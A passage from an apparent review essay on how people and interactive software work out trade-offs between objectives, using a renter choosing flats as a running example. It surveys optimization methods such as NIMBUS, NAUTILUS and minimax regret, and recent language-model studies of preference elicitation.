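Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described people who do something similar on their own. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for the three, but she can have a satisfactory level for each. If satisfactory jobs are easy to find, the levels rise as she searches. If such jobs are hard to find, the levels fall until one qualifies, though a persistent person may keep her levels and look at more jobs. Simon adds that experience can change what people want.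 For example, nobody knows how much she likes cheese until she has eaten some.

Suppose the renter begins with limits of 1050 euros and 35 minutes. None of the original five flats meets both, so on Simon's account she should relax one of them. R qualifies if she raises the rent limit to 1100 euros, and Q qualifies if she raises the commuting limit to 40 minutes. Simon's rule doesn't determine which limit to relax, and therefore which flat she will live in. She has to consider whether R's shorter commute is worth another 100 euros a month, which she had no reason to think about until her search failed.

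The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that governments work out their values in much the same way. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation who tries to list every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then to rate all possible policies against the list. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complex problem, and that administrators instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. If one policy would bring a little more employment and another a little less inflation, an administrator who picks the first has shown how he trades the two off at that point, without needing a view on which matters more in general. Choosing goals and analysing policies are "closely intertwined" in this approach, according to Lindblom's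 comparison of the two methods, which is reproduced in the University of Utah course notes *Muddling Through*. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small steps are good enough only if present policies are already fairly satisfactory. The renter has the same problem if she looks only at flats much like her current one.

### Before, after or during the search

*Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) classifies methods by when the person states her preferences. If she states them beforehand, a computer has to find only one option. But she must then have some idea of what is attainable and how the attributes conflict, as *Navigation in Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Allmendinger, Ehrgott and colleagues, 2015) points out.

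If she waits until afterwards, the computer first finds all the Pareto-optimal options, or a large sample of them, and she picks one. That works for five flats but would be impractical for the three-objective test problems in *ParetoChat*, which had about 4900 Pareto-optimal options on average.

Interactive methods let the decision maker state her preferences during the search, so the computer needs to find only the options that interest her. Miettinen and colleagues describe a typical sequence. The computer first shows her the best and worst attainable level of each attribute, along with a first option. She says what she would like to change, and the computer finds one or more new options. She then picks the best option so far and either stops or continues. She often spends the first rounds learning what is available and the later ones choosing within the region she likes.

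The person choosing may stop because she has found an option she wants, because she is tired, or because a rule in the software ends the search. If a rule ends it, she should confirm that she agrees. Miettinen and colleagues recommend paying more attention to "psychological convergence", meaning that the person has become convinced of her choice, than to whether the calculations have converged on the maximum of some function. This is sensible if no such function exists. But she can become convinced before she has seen an option she would have liked better.

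### Moving the targets

Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference-point method starts from targets. If no flat meets every target, his achievement function selects the one whose largest miss is smallest. A common way to compare misses in euros with misses in minutes is to divide each by the range on offer. The original five flats run from 900 to 1500 euros and from 12 to 55 minutes, so misses in euros are divided by 600 and misses in minutes by 43.

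Suppose the renter hopes for 900 euros and 20 minutes. The table gives each flat's largest shortfall with these targets, and with a second pair that she tries later:

| Flat | Rent, commute | Targets 900 and 20 | Targets 1200 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 900, 55 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Q | 1000, 40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| R | 1100, 30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| S | 1250, 20 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| T | 1500, 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

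The method returns R, which misses the rent target by 200 euros, a third of the range. To show her nearby alternatives, the computer also relaxes one target at a time by the distance between her targets and R. That distance is about 0.41, which corresponds to 244 euros of rent or 17.5 minutes of commuting. Relaxing the rent target by that much gives S, and relaxing the commuting target gives Q. She now has three real flats to compare and can see that no flat offers both a rent of 900 euros and a 20-minute commute.

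She decides that the short commute matters more and raises her rent target to 1200 euros. The method returns S, with a shortfall of 0.08. She can accept it, go back to R or try other targets. No rule determines which targets she tries next, and her successive targets needn't be consistent with one another.

She in effect told the computer, by raising the rent target to 1200 euros, that savings below that level hardly count. She may only have meant that she would pay 1200 if she had to. S costs 150 euros more than R and saves 10 minutes, so she should choose S only if a minute is worth at least 15 euros to her.

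Kok (1984), in *Tradeoff Information in Interactive Multiobjective Linear Programming Methods*, distinguishes the two figures in this comparison: the indifference trade-off, which the person would accept whatever is available, and the solution-space trade-off, which the available options allow. At R, she can save 10 euros for each extra minute by moving to Q, or pay 15 euros for each minute less by moving to S. If her own rate is between 10 and 15, neither move is an improvement, so she only has to judge whether her rate lies outside those limits. Kok found that common interactive methods gave people only part of the available trade-off information, and extended two of them to provide more.

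Comparing only neighbouring options can also stop the search too soon. Suppose there is also a flat Z, at 1180 euros and 27 minutes, and her rate is 16 euros per minute saved. Moving from R to Z would cost almost 27 euros per minute saved, so she refuses. But moving from R to S, the flat after Z, would cost only 15 euros per minute saved, so she would be better off with S. She therefore needs to see some options beyond the nearest ones before she stops.

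Another weakness is that the result depends on the ranges. If a flat at 850 euros and 90 minutes came on the market, the ranges would widen to 650 euros and 78 minutes, and her first targets would return Q instead of R. Analysts who use fixed weights have the same problem, but here she sees Q and can change her targets to correct the result.

Kok considers the objection that people can't set sensible targets without knowing the options, and replies that they can change the targets as they learn. That reply holds only if they continue past the first option, because someone who takes the first flat on the screen has chosen by targets set in advance.

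### Saying what may get worse

In NIMBUS, a method that Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä developed, the person starts with a current option and sorts the attributes into up to five classes. She can ask for an attribute to improve as far as possible, improve up to a stated level, or stay at least as good as it is. She can also let it get worse up to a limit or change freely. At least one attribute must improve and at least one must be allowed to get worse, which reminds her that no Pareto-optimal flat can be better than another in every respect.

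Suppose she is looking at R and wants to cut the commute to 20 minutes, and will let the rent rise to 1200 euros. NIMBUS can run up to four calculations on the same answers. One treats 1200 euros as a strict limit and returns R again, because no flat closer to work is that cheap. The other three treat it as a target, and all return S, at 1250 euros. She didn't say whether her limit was strict, and may not have known. Seeing both flats lets her decide whether the extra 50 euros matter.

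NIMBUS also lets her save options, return to them and ask for others in between. This freedom doesn't require elaborate software. In the GUESS method, the person names levels she would like, sees the result and guesses again, with no help in choosing the next guess. Miettinen and colleagues report that it did surprisingly well in several comparisons with other interactive methods, possibly because people felt in control.

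NAUTILUS instead starts the person at a point that combines the worst levels on offer, here 1500 euros and 55 minutes. Every step improves both attributes, and she decides only how to divide the improvement between them. NAUTILUS's designers cite evidence that losses affect people more than gains do. If she started from a Pareto-optimal flat, moving to any other Pareto-optimal flat would mean giving something up, and she might stay near the first one for that reason alone.

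Suppose she plans two steps and first gives rent and commute 50 points each out of 100. The computer finds that this direction leads to R and goes halfway, to 1300 euros and 42.5 minutes. No such flat exists, but the point limits which flats she can still reach. P is no longer possible because its commute is longer than 42.5 minutes, nor is T, because its rent is above 1300 euros. She can still get Q, R or S. If she now gives 80 of the 100 points to the commute, the second step takes her to S.

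She has not had to give anything up along the way, but she still made a trade-off when she divided her points equally in the first step. That ruled out P and T, perhaps without her noticing. She can go back if she regrets it. *NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which she watches the reachable range of each attribute shrink as she moves, and can change her targets, limits, speed or direction at any time.

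Ruiz and colleagues also expect people to be more satisfied with an option if they started from a very bad one. This advantage is doubtful because, although the renter may like S better after imagining a flat at 1500 euros and 55 minutes, S is the same either way and she will soon forget the imaginary flat. A better argument for NAUTILUS is that people who find trade-offs stressful may stop searching early if every step requires one.

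### Asking only what could change the choice

The computer could direct the search instead of the renter, by choosing questions for her and keeping track of what her answers rule out. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed such a method using minimax regret, a criterion the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose earlier comparisons have shown that her trade-off rate is between 10 and 12.5 euros a minute, and flat W is available at 1220 euros and 20 minutes. Let c(x, r) be the rent of flat x plus r times its commute. If her true rate is r and she takes x when y would have been better, she loses c(x, r) − c(y, r). The largest regret she risks by taking x is

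MR(x) = max over r and y of [c(x, r) − c(y, r)]

where r runs over the rates she might have and y over all the flats. The computer recommends the flat with the smallest MR.

| Flat | Largest regret (euros a month) | Rate at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 12.5 |
| W | 20 | 10 |
| Q | 30 | 12.5 |
| S | 50 | 10 |
| P | 117.5 | 12.5 |
| T | 220 | 10 |

It therefore recommends R. She can stop here if a possible loss of 5 euros doesn't bother her, although she still doesn't know her exact rate and R may not be her best flat.

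If she wants to be certain, the computer should ask whether a minute is worth more than 12 euros to her, because R and W tie at that rate. W is best if her rate is higher, and otherwise R is. Asking about 11.25, the middle of the range, would tell the computer more about her rate but would be less useful for choosing a flat. An answer of "less" would settle the choice, but an answer of "more" would leave both flats possible and her largest regret from taking R still at 5 euros.

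With many attributes, finding the best possible question can take too much computation. In 2006, Boutilier, Relu Patrascu, Pascal Poupart and Dale Schuurmans proposed a shortcut, which is to ask about something that affects the comparison between the currently recommended option and the rival that would cause the most regret. Robust ordinal regression, which keeps every value function that fits a person's answers, uses the same kind of information. Minimax regret adds a recommendation when several options could still be best, and a figure for what the person might lose by following it.

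That figure is reliable only if her answers are. If she says that a minute is worth more than 12 euros when she would really pay 11, the computer permanently excludes her true rate. It then recommends W and calculates a largest regret of zero, while she is losing 10 euros a month.

### Allowing for uncertain answers

Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the possible rates. Suppose every rate from 10 to 12.5 is equally likely. On average, R is better than W by 7.5 euros a month, so the renter should take R unless she learns more. Her rate has a 20% chance of being above 12, in which case W is better by 2.5 euros on average. An accurate answer to the question of whether her rate is above 12 would therefore be worth 20% of 2.5, or half a euro a month. If thinking about the question is more trouble than that, she should skip it.

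The two criteria can lead to different recommendations. If there were a 90% chance that her rate was above 12, W would be better by 1.25 euros on average, assuming that all rates within each side of 12 are equally likely. R would still be the minimax regret choice, because that criterion doesn't depend on how likely each rate is. Leaving out probabilities is an advantage if nobody has any basis for assigning them, but it wastes information if the computer has learned from many similar renters. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed starting with probabilities that could come from such a population. In their method, the computer always asks the question with the highest expected value and stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation is small enough.

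Probabilities can also account for mistaken answers. Suppose, as before, that all rates from 10 to 12.5 are equally likely, and that the renter answers the question about 12 wrongly one time in ten. If she says that a minute is worth more than 12 euros, the chance that it really is rises from 20% to 69%. R is still the better choice on average, because she loses more by wrongly taking W than by wrongly taking R. If she gives the same answer after thinking about the question afresh, the chance rises to 95%, and W becomes the better choice. The second answer counts for this much only if its errors are independent of the first answer's. If she repeats her answer to seem consistent, it adds little evidence.

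To trust the result, a person may also want to know what the computer has concluded about her preferences. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) describe a method that shows her this in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*. The method learns from her choices between pairs of options and represents her preferences as a tree of cut-offs that she can read. Each cut-off splits the options by one attribute, such as whether the commute is longer than 35 minutes. A split scores 1 if all the preferred options fall on one side and all the rejected ones on the other, and less if some pairs are not separated or are separated the other way round. The method then uses Bayesian estimates of how much she likes each resulting group to help select the next pair. In simulations it was better than two rivals at finding the person's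 favourite option, although its final set of options as a whole was slightly worse on average.

A readable tree can still be wrong about what the renter wants. Suppose she prefers R to Q, R to P and S to P. A split at 35 minutes separates these pairs perfectly, but so does a split at 1050 euros, because she prefers the more expensive flat in each pair. From this score alone, the computer can't distinguish a liking for short commutes from a liking for high rents. If the tree split on rent, she would probably spot the mistake on reading it, which is a good reason to show it to her.

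### Solving the problem before the weights are known

Finding a new option takes no time when the options are five flats, but it can take hours when each option is a strategy that a machine has to learn. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several objectives. For example, a delivery robot should be fast and use little energy. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in every situation. If its owner will decide only later how much speed matters relative to energy use, the robot can learn a coverage set, which contains a best policy for each weighting she might choose.

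Let V(π) be the list of average results that policy π achieves, one for each objective. A set C is a convex coverage set if, for every list of weights w,

max over π in C of w · V(π) = max over all π of w · V(π)

where w · V(π) is the weighted sum. Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan showed in 2008 how to learn the best policies for all weights at the same time. Diederik Roijers and colleagues set out in a 2013 survey when this is useful: the weights may be unknown during learning, or the person may find it easier to pick from a set of results than to state any weights.

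The original five flats are a small example. P is best for rates up to 6.7 euros a minute, Q from there to 10, R to 15, S to 31 and T above that. Anyone who knows her rate can look up the best flat for it, and do so again if her rate changes, without a new search. The robot's owner can likewise ask for speed on a busy day and low energy use on a quiet one.

The value functions a coverage set is meant to cover determine which options it can leave out. Flat Z is not best at any constant trade-off rate, so a convex coverage set doesn't need it. But Z is the right flat for a renter who must reach a nursery within 28 minutes. A larger set that keeps every Pareto-optimal result would include Z.

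Averages can also hide how much a policy's results vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose one route home always takes 28 minutes. Another takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 50 on the fifth, which makes 26 on average. If the fares are the same, the second route dominates the first on average results, so even the larger set may omit the first. But the second route would make her late for the nursery once a week. Designers have to know before the learning starts whether people care about the average result or the result on each occasion, a distinction Conor Hayes and colleagues discussed in a 2022 guide to the field.

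### Two recent systems

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines revisable goals with Bayesian learning in a system called Active-MoSH. For each attribute, the user sets a target, called a soft bound, and a requirement, called a hard bound. The main example is brachytherapy for cervical cancer, which places a radiation source near the tumour. A clinician may hope to cover more than 95% of the tumour, refuse to go below 90%, and set a strict limit on the dose to the bladder.

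In each round the system shows a few treatment plans, and the clinician moves one bound. The system treats the plans closest to the moved bound as the ones that now interest her most, and updates its probabilities for her bounds and weights accordingly. A second component searches just outside her bounds for plans that are much better in some other respect. This search is meant to reassure her that she hasn't missed anything, or to show her that she is giving up more than she thought by keeping a bound where it is.

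Chen and colleagues tested the system with 21 online workers, who chose AI-generated magazine covers that could be more realistic or more vividly coloured. By the second round, people using the bounds had found better covers than people who compared pairs or ranked all the images, but their lead over those who ranked only their top three was not statistically significant. People using the bounds rated their trust in the results at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 to 4.0 for the other methods, but they also rated the mental effort higher, at 3.75 compared with 2.25 to 3.0. The instructions described the cover needed for each magazine, and the researchers had assigned each description a target. The study therefore shows how well people can use bounds to pursue a goal they have been given, but gives little evidence about whether bounds help people work out what they want themselves.

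In the medical test, one expert used the system to plan treatment for three past patients, with half an hour for each. Chen and colleagues scored the plans by averaging six measures relative to the plan that doctors had originally approved. The expert's plans averaged 1.11 with Active-MoSH and about 0.8 with pairwise comparisons or rankings. For one patient, the new plan covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved plan (96.0% compared with 95.6%) and gave a lower dose to the bladder. The results are promising and the task was realistic, but the test involved only one expert and three cases.

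ParetoChat, from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, lets people say what they want in ordinary language. A language model turns a request such as "the cost increased too much, is there anything in between?" into weights, targets, priorities or limits. A conventional optimization program then finds an option, and the language model explains it. The user can see the model's translation of her request and correct it.

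In simulations, another language model played the user. It didn't know the value function it was supposed to satisfy, but could find out the value of any option it had seen. It looked at about five to seven options per problem with ParetoChat, compared with nine to 25 with NIMBUS or the reference-point method. In a two-objective packing problem where the hidden function was a weighted sum, ParetoChat's final choices were the best of the three methods on average, less than 1% of the way from the best Pareto-optimal option to the worst. When the function was curved, its final choices were the worst of the three in every type of problem. On three-objective problems with a weighted sum, the simulated user found the best option in nine of 30 runs when told to continue for at least 15 rounds, compared with one of 30 without that instruction, though a human user might have given up much earlier.

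In a trial on past delivery data, the system translated a user's clearly stated goal into a strong preference. The user asked for the plan with the least delivery delay, and the system gave delay a weight of 0.8, which produced a plan with 288 minutes of delay in total. When the user asked how low the delay could go, the system returned the same plan. After a third request, it raised the weight to 0.9 and found a plan with 285 minutes. It gave delay absolute priority only after the user named the lexicographic method. The resulting plan also had 285 minutes of delivery delay, but another kind of delay got worse, so the previous plan dominated it.

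### What has to stay the same

All these methods let the renter change her mind about how much rent or commuting time she will accept. They help much less if she discovers that something else matters. ParetoChat assumes that its list of objectives covers everything relevant, and has no systematic way to detect missing ones.

An incomplete list of attributes can even hide the flats she needs to see. Flat L costs 950 euros and has a 30-minute commute, but its tenant has to look after the landlord. On rent and commute alone, L dominates both Q and R, so a method that shows only Pareto-optimal flats will show neither of them. Once the renter has read the lease and decided that she doesn't want the duties, she may like Q and R best, but no target or weight for rent and commute will make the method show them. Someone has to add the duties as an attribute or remove L. Miettinen and colleagues warn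 that the real Pareto-optimal set may remain unknown if some objectives haven't been made explicit.

Many methods also assume that the person's preferences stay the same while the computer learns about them. In the Chebyshev method, for example, she repeatedly picks her favourite from a sample of options, and the computer narrows the range of weights around her choice and can't restore the weights it has discarded. Active-MoSH treats every bound a user sets as an imprecise report of one true bound. If the renter first sets a rent limit of 1000 euros and then, after seeing some flats, raises it to 1200, a system that averaged the two figures would estimate her limit at 1100. That is reasonable if she was unsure all along, but if she has learned that her first limit was unrealistic, the estimate should be 1200.

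According to behavioural research by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, which ParetoChat cites, people return to options they had rejected, make mistakes and learn preferences they didn't have at the start, and their final choice may depend on where they began. Allmendinger and colleagues expect different starting points to lead to the same choice only under certain assumptions about the person's value function and consistency.

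The reference-point method and NIMBUS require less of her, because each new set of targets or classes can replace the old one. But neither shows her how much she might gain by continuing. She may keep returning to earlier requests, asking for a shorter commute, then a lower rent, then a shorter commute again. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that software could detect such cycles and point them out.

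A method that relies on stable preferences can also allow for a change of mind if it keeps a record of each answer. Suppose the renter's range of 10 to 12.5 euros a minute came from her preferring R to Q and Q to S. She then tries the train, finds she can read on it, and withdraws the first answer. Her rate could now be anything from 0 to 12.5. The flat with the smallest possible regret changes from R to Q, and that regret rises from 5 euros a month to 100, so she has good reason to answer more questions before she signs a lease.

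## Does showing options work better than asking for goals?

Interactive methods rest on the idea that a renter's reactions to real flats reveal things she couldn't have said beforehand. To test this fairly, researchers would ask some people about their wishes, show options to others, and compare the choices that result from equal effort. Zhang and colleagues came closest in 2026, but they used a simulated traveller instead of real ones.

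In one set-up, an AI agent receives a travel request and may revise it after consulting the traveller. A second AI system, the planner, then looks for a trip that satisfies the revised request. The planner can't consult the traveller, so its success depends heavily on how good the revision is.

### A traveller with hidden preferences

The simulated traveller has six preferences of low, medium or high importance. A plan gains utility where it does better than she expects, loses utility where it falls short, and loses more if it goes far over budget. She accepts a plan p if it respects her one deal-breaker and

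U(p) ≥ U(p₀) − 0.05

where p₀ is the best plan that satisfies her original request. The agent doesn't know her utilities or which of her stated conditions is the deal-breaker.

Each request leaves out a trade-off that the traveller would accept. In one case, she asks for a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah, with a total cost of at most 1400 dollars, lodging rated at least 3.0, and restaurants that list at most two cuisines on average. She cares little about the number of cuisines and a lot about the price of meals, which her request doesn't mention. She would accept 51,915 of the 7.4 million possible plans, but only 20 plans meet her request, and she would accept seven of those.

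The agent can repair such a request with a condition of the form "A, or a weaker version of A together with B". Here a good repair is "at most two cuisines, or at most six if meals cost no more than 56 dollars on average". The request then allows 2680 plans, and she would accept 81% of them.

Across 88 travel cases, the planner found an acceptable plan in 12% with the original request and in 55% with one correct trade-off added. Ignoring all the user's conditions led to an acceptable plan in only 8%. In 87 shopping cases, adding the trade-off raised the success rate from 26% to 38%, and with a different planner from 22% to 57%. These results show how much a missing trade-off can lower the success rate, but not how often real requests lack one, because Zhang and colleagues built every simulated user around such a trade-off and kept only cases where it made enough difference.

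They also checked the simulation with 20 students, who each read six travellers' profiles and chose between two plans on the traveller's behalf, one that met the request and one that didn't. When the plan outside the request offered the right compensation, six to eight of the ten students who saw it chose it. When it offered something the traveller didn't care about, at most five did. The simulation matched 76% of individual choices, the highest score any fixed set of answers could get given how much the students disagreed. But because the students were shown the traveller's preferences, their answers support the simulation's way of weighing known preferences and aren't evidence for its account of how people discover their own.

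### Questions against plans

The agent had ten units of feedback for each case. Asking the traveller a question used one unit, as did showing her a plan and hearing whether she would accept it. Zhang and colleagues ran four strategies with the same model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and scored each revised request by how well the plans it allowed matched the plans the traveller would accept.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the acceptable plans that the request allows, and precision is the share of the allowed plans that are acceptable. Both count a plan by its distance from the acceptance threshold, |U(p) − τ|, where τ = U(p₀) − 0.05. If a request allows one plan that is 0.1 above the threshold and one that is 0.3 below it, precision is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The match score for each case is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either precision P or recall R is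 low. The table gives averages over the 88 cases, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| How the agent revised the request | Precision | Recall | Match score | Acceptable plan found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22 |
| Using its own judgement | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19 |
| Showing single plans outside the request | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35 |
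| Showing pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26 |
| Correct trade-off added | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55 |

Showing single plans nearly tripled the match score that asking achieved. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was wider, at 13.8 to 2.6.

The Savannah case shows why asking did so badly. The agent used all ten units on questions and learned, for example, that the traveller prefers restaurants with fewer cuisines. This was true but gave the agent no reason to relax the limit. Another agent showed her ten plans outside the request and found that she would accept three cuisines and a little overspending. It loosened both limits step by step, and the planner then found a $1,514 trip that she accepted.

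However, the rules let the agent ask about only one attribute at a time, either which direction the simulated traveller preferred or how much it mattered to her. The agent couldn't ask whether she would accept more cuisines in return for cheaper meals. A human travel agent might well ask that, and the traveller's fixed utilities would have determined the answer. So the experiment shows that reactions to whole plans were more useful than answers about single attributes. It doesn't compare showing plans with asking about trade-offs, as an adviser does when asking the renter whether a minute is worth more than 12 euros to her.

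Equal budgets may not mean equal effort either. A person can say she likes cheap meals faster than she can judge a three-day itinerary. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues assigned one unit to choosing between two options, two to adjusting a bound, and k to ranking k options, to reflect the thought each requires. *ParetoChat* counts every option a user has to inspect as part of the mental load. By either standard, ten plans might take a real traveller more effort than ten short questions.

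### Why higher recall did not always help

A planner delivers only one plan. If the request allows almost no acceptable plans, each one the agent adds back improves the planner's chances. Once the planner has enough acceptable plans to choose from, the unacceptable ones become the bigger problem. In the tests with single plans, recall kept rising after the first four units of feedback, but the planner succeeded no more often. Compared with the correct trade-off, final recall was fairly close, but precision was only about half as high and the planner succeeded 20 percentage points less often.

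The agents loosened limits for every plan, when they should have done so only for plans with another benefit that made up for it. Testing pairs of plans was meant to prevent this, but in just 28 of the 88 cases the agent ended with a trade-off between two things the traveller cared about. Its match score in those 28 cases was 20.1, not far below the 23.7 for the correct trade-off.

Agents that were free to mix questions, plans and their own judgement spent only about a tenth of their actions showing plans. Those that showed more plans outside the request had higher recall. Gemini led the planner to an acceptable plan in 31% to 36% of cases when free to mix, and in 35% when restricted to showing single plans. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43% to 47% and 39%. Showing plans made the revised requests a better match overall, but it didn't make the final trip more likely to be acceptable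 than a free mixture did.

The most serious limit Zhang and colleagues name is that the traveller's preferences never change. Real people may form preferences as they look, judge similar plans inconsistently, or settle for something good enough. Each case contains only one planted trade-off, and the score covers only the options in that case. In the Savannah example, the agent that tested pairs of plans concluded that the traveller would accept more cuisines if the restaurants had high ratings. Ratings mattered little to her, but the planner still found an acceptable trip. In a city where highly rated restaurants are expensive, the same rule could lead to trips she would reject.

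### Wishes that become definite

Kim and colleagues simulated a user who starts out knowing less about her own wishes. Their system, DiscoverLLM, trains language models to help with open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The simulated user's wishes form a tree that runs from general to specific, for example from an animal to a pet to a cat. At first she can mention only the general ones. She becomes aware of a specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. She also starts to recognize what she wants after seeing enough options that are close but wrong.

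The assistant's reward for each turn is

(number of wishes newly discovered) − (penalty for a long reply)

with the penalty capped at 1, so that discovering a wish is always worth at least as much as being brief. Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in conversations of five turns. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen uncovered 45.2% of the wishes that distinguished good assistants from bad ones. The same model without training, but with an instruction to help users discover what they want, uncovered 39.0% and wrote about half as much again. In technical writing, training brought Llama no gain.

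Vague questions worked poorly here too. When instructed to help users discover their wishes, untrained Llama mostly asked for clarification that the user couldn't give, and it did worse than without the instruction. Qwen offered concrete options instead and improved. But in the simulation, users can't answer "what type of pet?" although they can answer "would you like a cat?", so the advantage comes from being specific, which a question can be as much as a draft.

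Constantly offering alternatives did not help either. One version of Qwen offered them in most turns and uncovered slightly fewer wishes in creative writing than the untrained model, which nearly always wrote a single draft and then revised it. The most successful version alternated between offering options and developing one of them. This makes sense because a person may need to see a story with a pet in it before she can tell that she wants the pet to be a cat.

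Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Among DiscoverLLM users, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. DiscoverLLM users were also more satisfied with their writing and took less time, though some found its options overwhelming or too standardised.

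The researchers found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of the 75 conversations, which supports their assumption that wishes mostly become more specific. But the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, and people may be slower to change their minds about a flat or a career. The low number of reversals also can't show that people had these wishes beforehand, because someone who adopts the assistant's suggestion and keeps it doesn't reverse a preference either.

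### Predicting later judgements

An earlier experiment, reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), compared advance statements with questions. The paper introduced GATE, a method in which a language model interviews a person and then predicts that person's judgements. The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks, which were choosing articles to read, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and specifying which email addresses a program should accept as valid.

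Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or invented examples for them to judge. In the article task, further groups labelled existing examples. All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written. If it gave a "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved per minute of the person's time.

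GPT-4 often predicted people's judgements better after interviewing them than after reading their own descriptions or labels. Participants also found the interviews less effort, and said the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The written descriptions are much like the renter's note, and the new cases are like flats she hasn't seen, so the result is fairly direct evidence that a person's first statement leaves out useful information. It doesn't show that options work better than questions, because GATE includes both. Participants also judged the new cases after the interview, which may have shaped their views. Someone who has just told GPT-4 that a starving child may steal bread will probably want her later answers to be consistent with that.

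*TO-GATE* (2025), a later paper in this line of work, replaces the human participants with language models, which play both the questioner and the person who answers. It uses conversations generated by GPT-4 to train a model to avoid unhelpful questions and to summarise what it has learned. The paper reports better results than earlier methods but notes that real conversations might differ.

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such systems misunderstand the problem. They say AI alignment has a "Fantasia problem", in which assistants treat a request as a finished statement of intent when the person is still working out what she wants. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. They used examples from writing, education and advice to test two systems trained for longer conversations.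 STaR-GATE, a predecessor of TO-GATE, tended to ask generic questions that delayed help. CollabLLM often produced a polished answer before the user had made the important decisions.

These are the researchers' own examples and not a trial with users, but their worry about polished answers also applies to showing options, because an early draft may limit what the person considers afterwards. Jo and colleagues propose measuring this by how closely the final result resembles the assistant's early suggestions. A close resemblance could also mean that the first suggestion was good, so the measure would need a comparison group that saw different suggestions. Jo and colleagues also propose asking people some time later how satisfied they are, because an interaction can feel successful and still serve a person badly. Participants in the DiscoverLLM study gave their ratings as soon as they finished.

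### Trials of interactive methods

Researchers have tested interactive methods for balancing several objectives for decades, but not always with real people. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, reviewed 48 experiments from 45 papers. People made the choices in 30 of them. A utility function replaced the person in 15, and an artificial decision-maker did in the other three. An artificial decision-maker is usually a program that generates new targets from a fixed core of preferences and the current situation.

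Even the 30 experiments with people provide limited evidence. Eighteen had a single participant, often one of the paper's authors, who invented preferences to demonstrate a new method. The other 12 mostly used students or university staff, and domain experts took part in only four experiments. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists studies of related methods, many of which also used students. In one exception, 115 people who nominate validators for the Polkadot blockchain tested strategies for choosing which questions to ask about that task.

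When a utility function stood in for a person, researchers could calculate how close the final option came to the best one. When people made the choices, researchers mainly asked how satisfied or confident they were, how easy the method was to use and how long it took. Unlike a utility function, people get tired, learn and become attached to their starting point. In one experiment with 84 students, their final choices depended on where they had started.

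Only three of the 48 experiments compared an interactive method with a non-interactive one, and none of the three involved people. The non-interactive methods calculated a range of good options to choose from afterwards. So Afsar and colleagues report no experiment comparing outcomes for people who stated their goals once with outcomes for people who revised them as they went along.

A later experiment at the University of Málaga, with 164 students, was large enough to compare three interactive methods. Each student worked on a problem with economic, social and environmental objectives, using either the reference-point method, NIMBUS or E-NAUTILUS (a version of NAUTILUS).

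Students were most satisfied with their final solution after using NIMBUS, while E-NAUTILUS took the least effort. Afterwards, only 50 of the 164 students wrote that their final solution was similar to what they had imagined at the start. The share was lowest for the reference-point method, at seven out of 56. Many of the others had hoped for high levels of both the economic and the environmental objective and found that they couldn't have both, so the difference doesn't mean that they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

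People also stop using interactive methods early. Afsar and colleagues note that users in real applications go through surprisingly few rounds, possibly because every further step means giving something up. In Málaga, about 45% of the students using NIMBUS and 36% of those using reference points stopped before the fourth round. Most students said they stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution. E-NAUTILUS sets a number of rounds at the start and doesn't require losses along the way. Everyone using it reached the fourth round, and they found the process less tiring even though it took longer.

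Researchers could test whether people stop too soon by asking some of those who want to stop to continue for several more rounds, then seeing how many still prefer their earlier choice.

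## What speaks for fixing goals before seeing the options?

Interactive methods rely on a person's reactions to options, but those reactions may be a worse guide to what she wants than the note she wrote beforehand. Suppose the renter visits S, which costs 1250 euros a month and is 20 minutes from work, and loves its balcony. She then decides that she cared most about a short commute all along. If the balcony had belonged to P, which is cheap and far away, she might have decided that she cared most about low rent.

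### Criteria that follow the favourite

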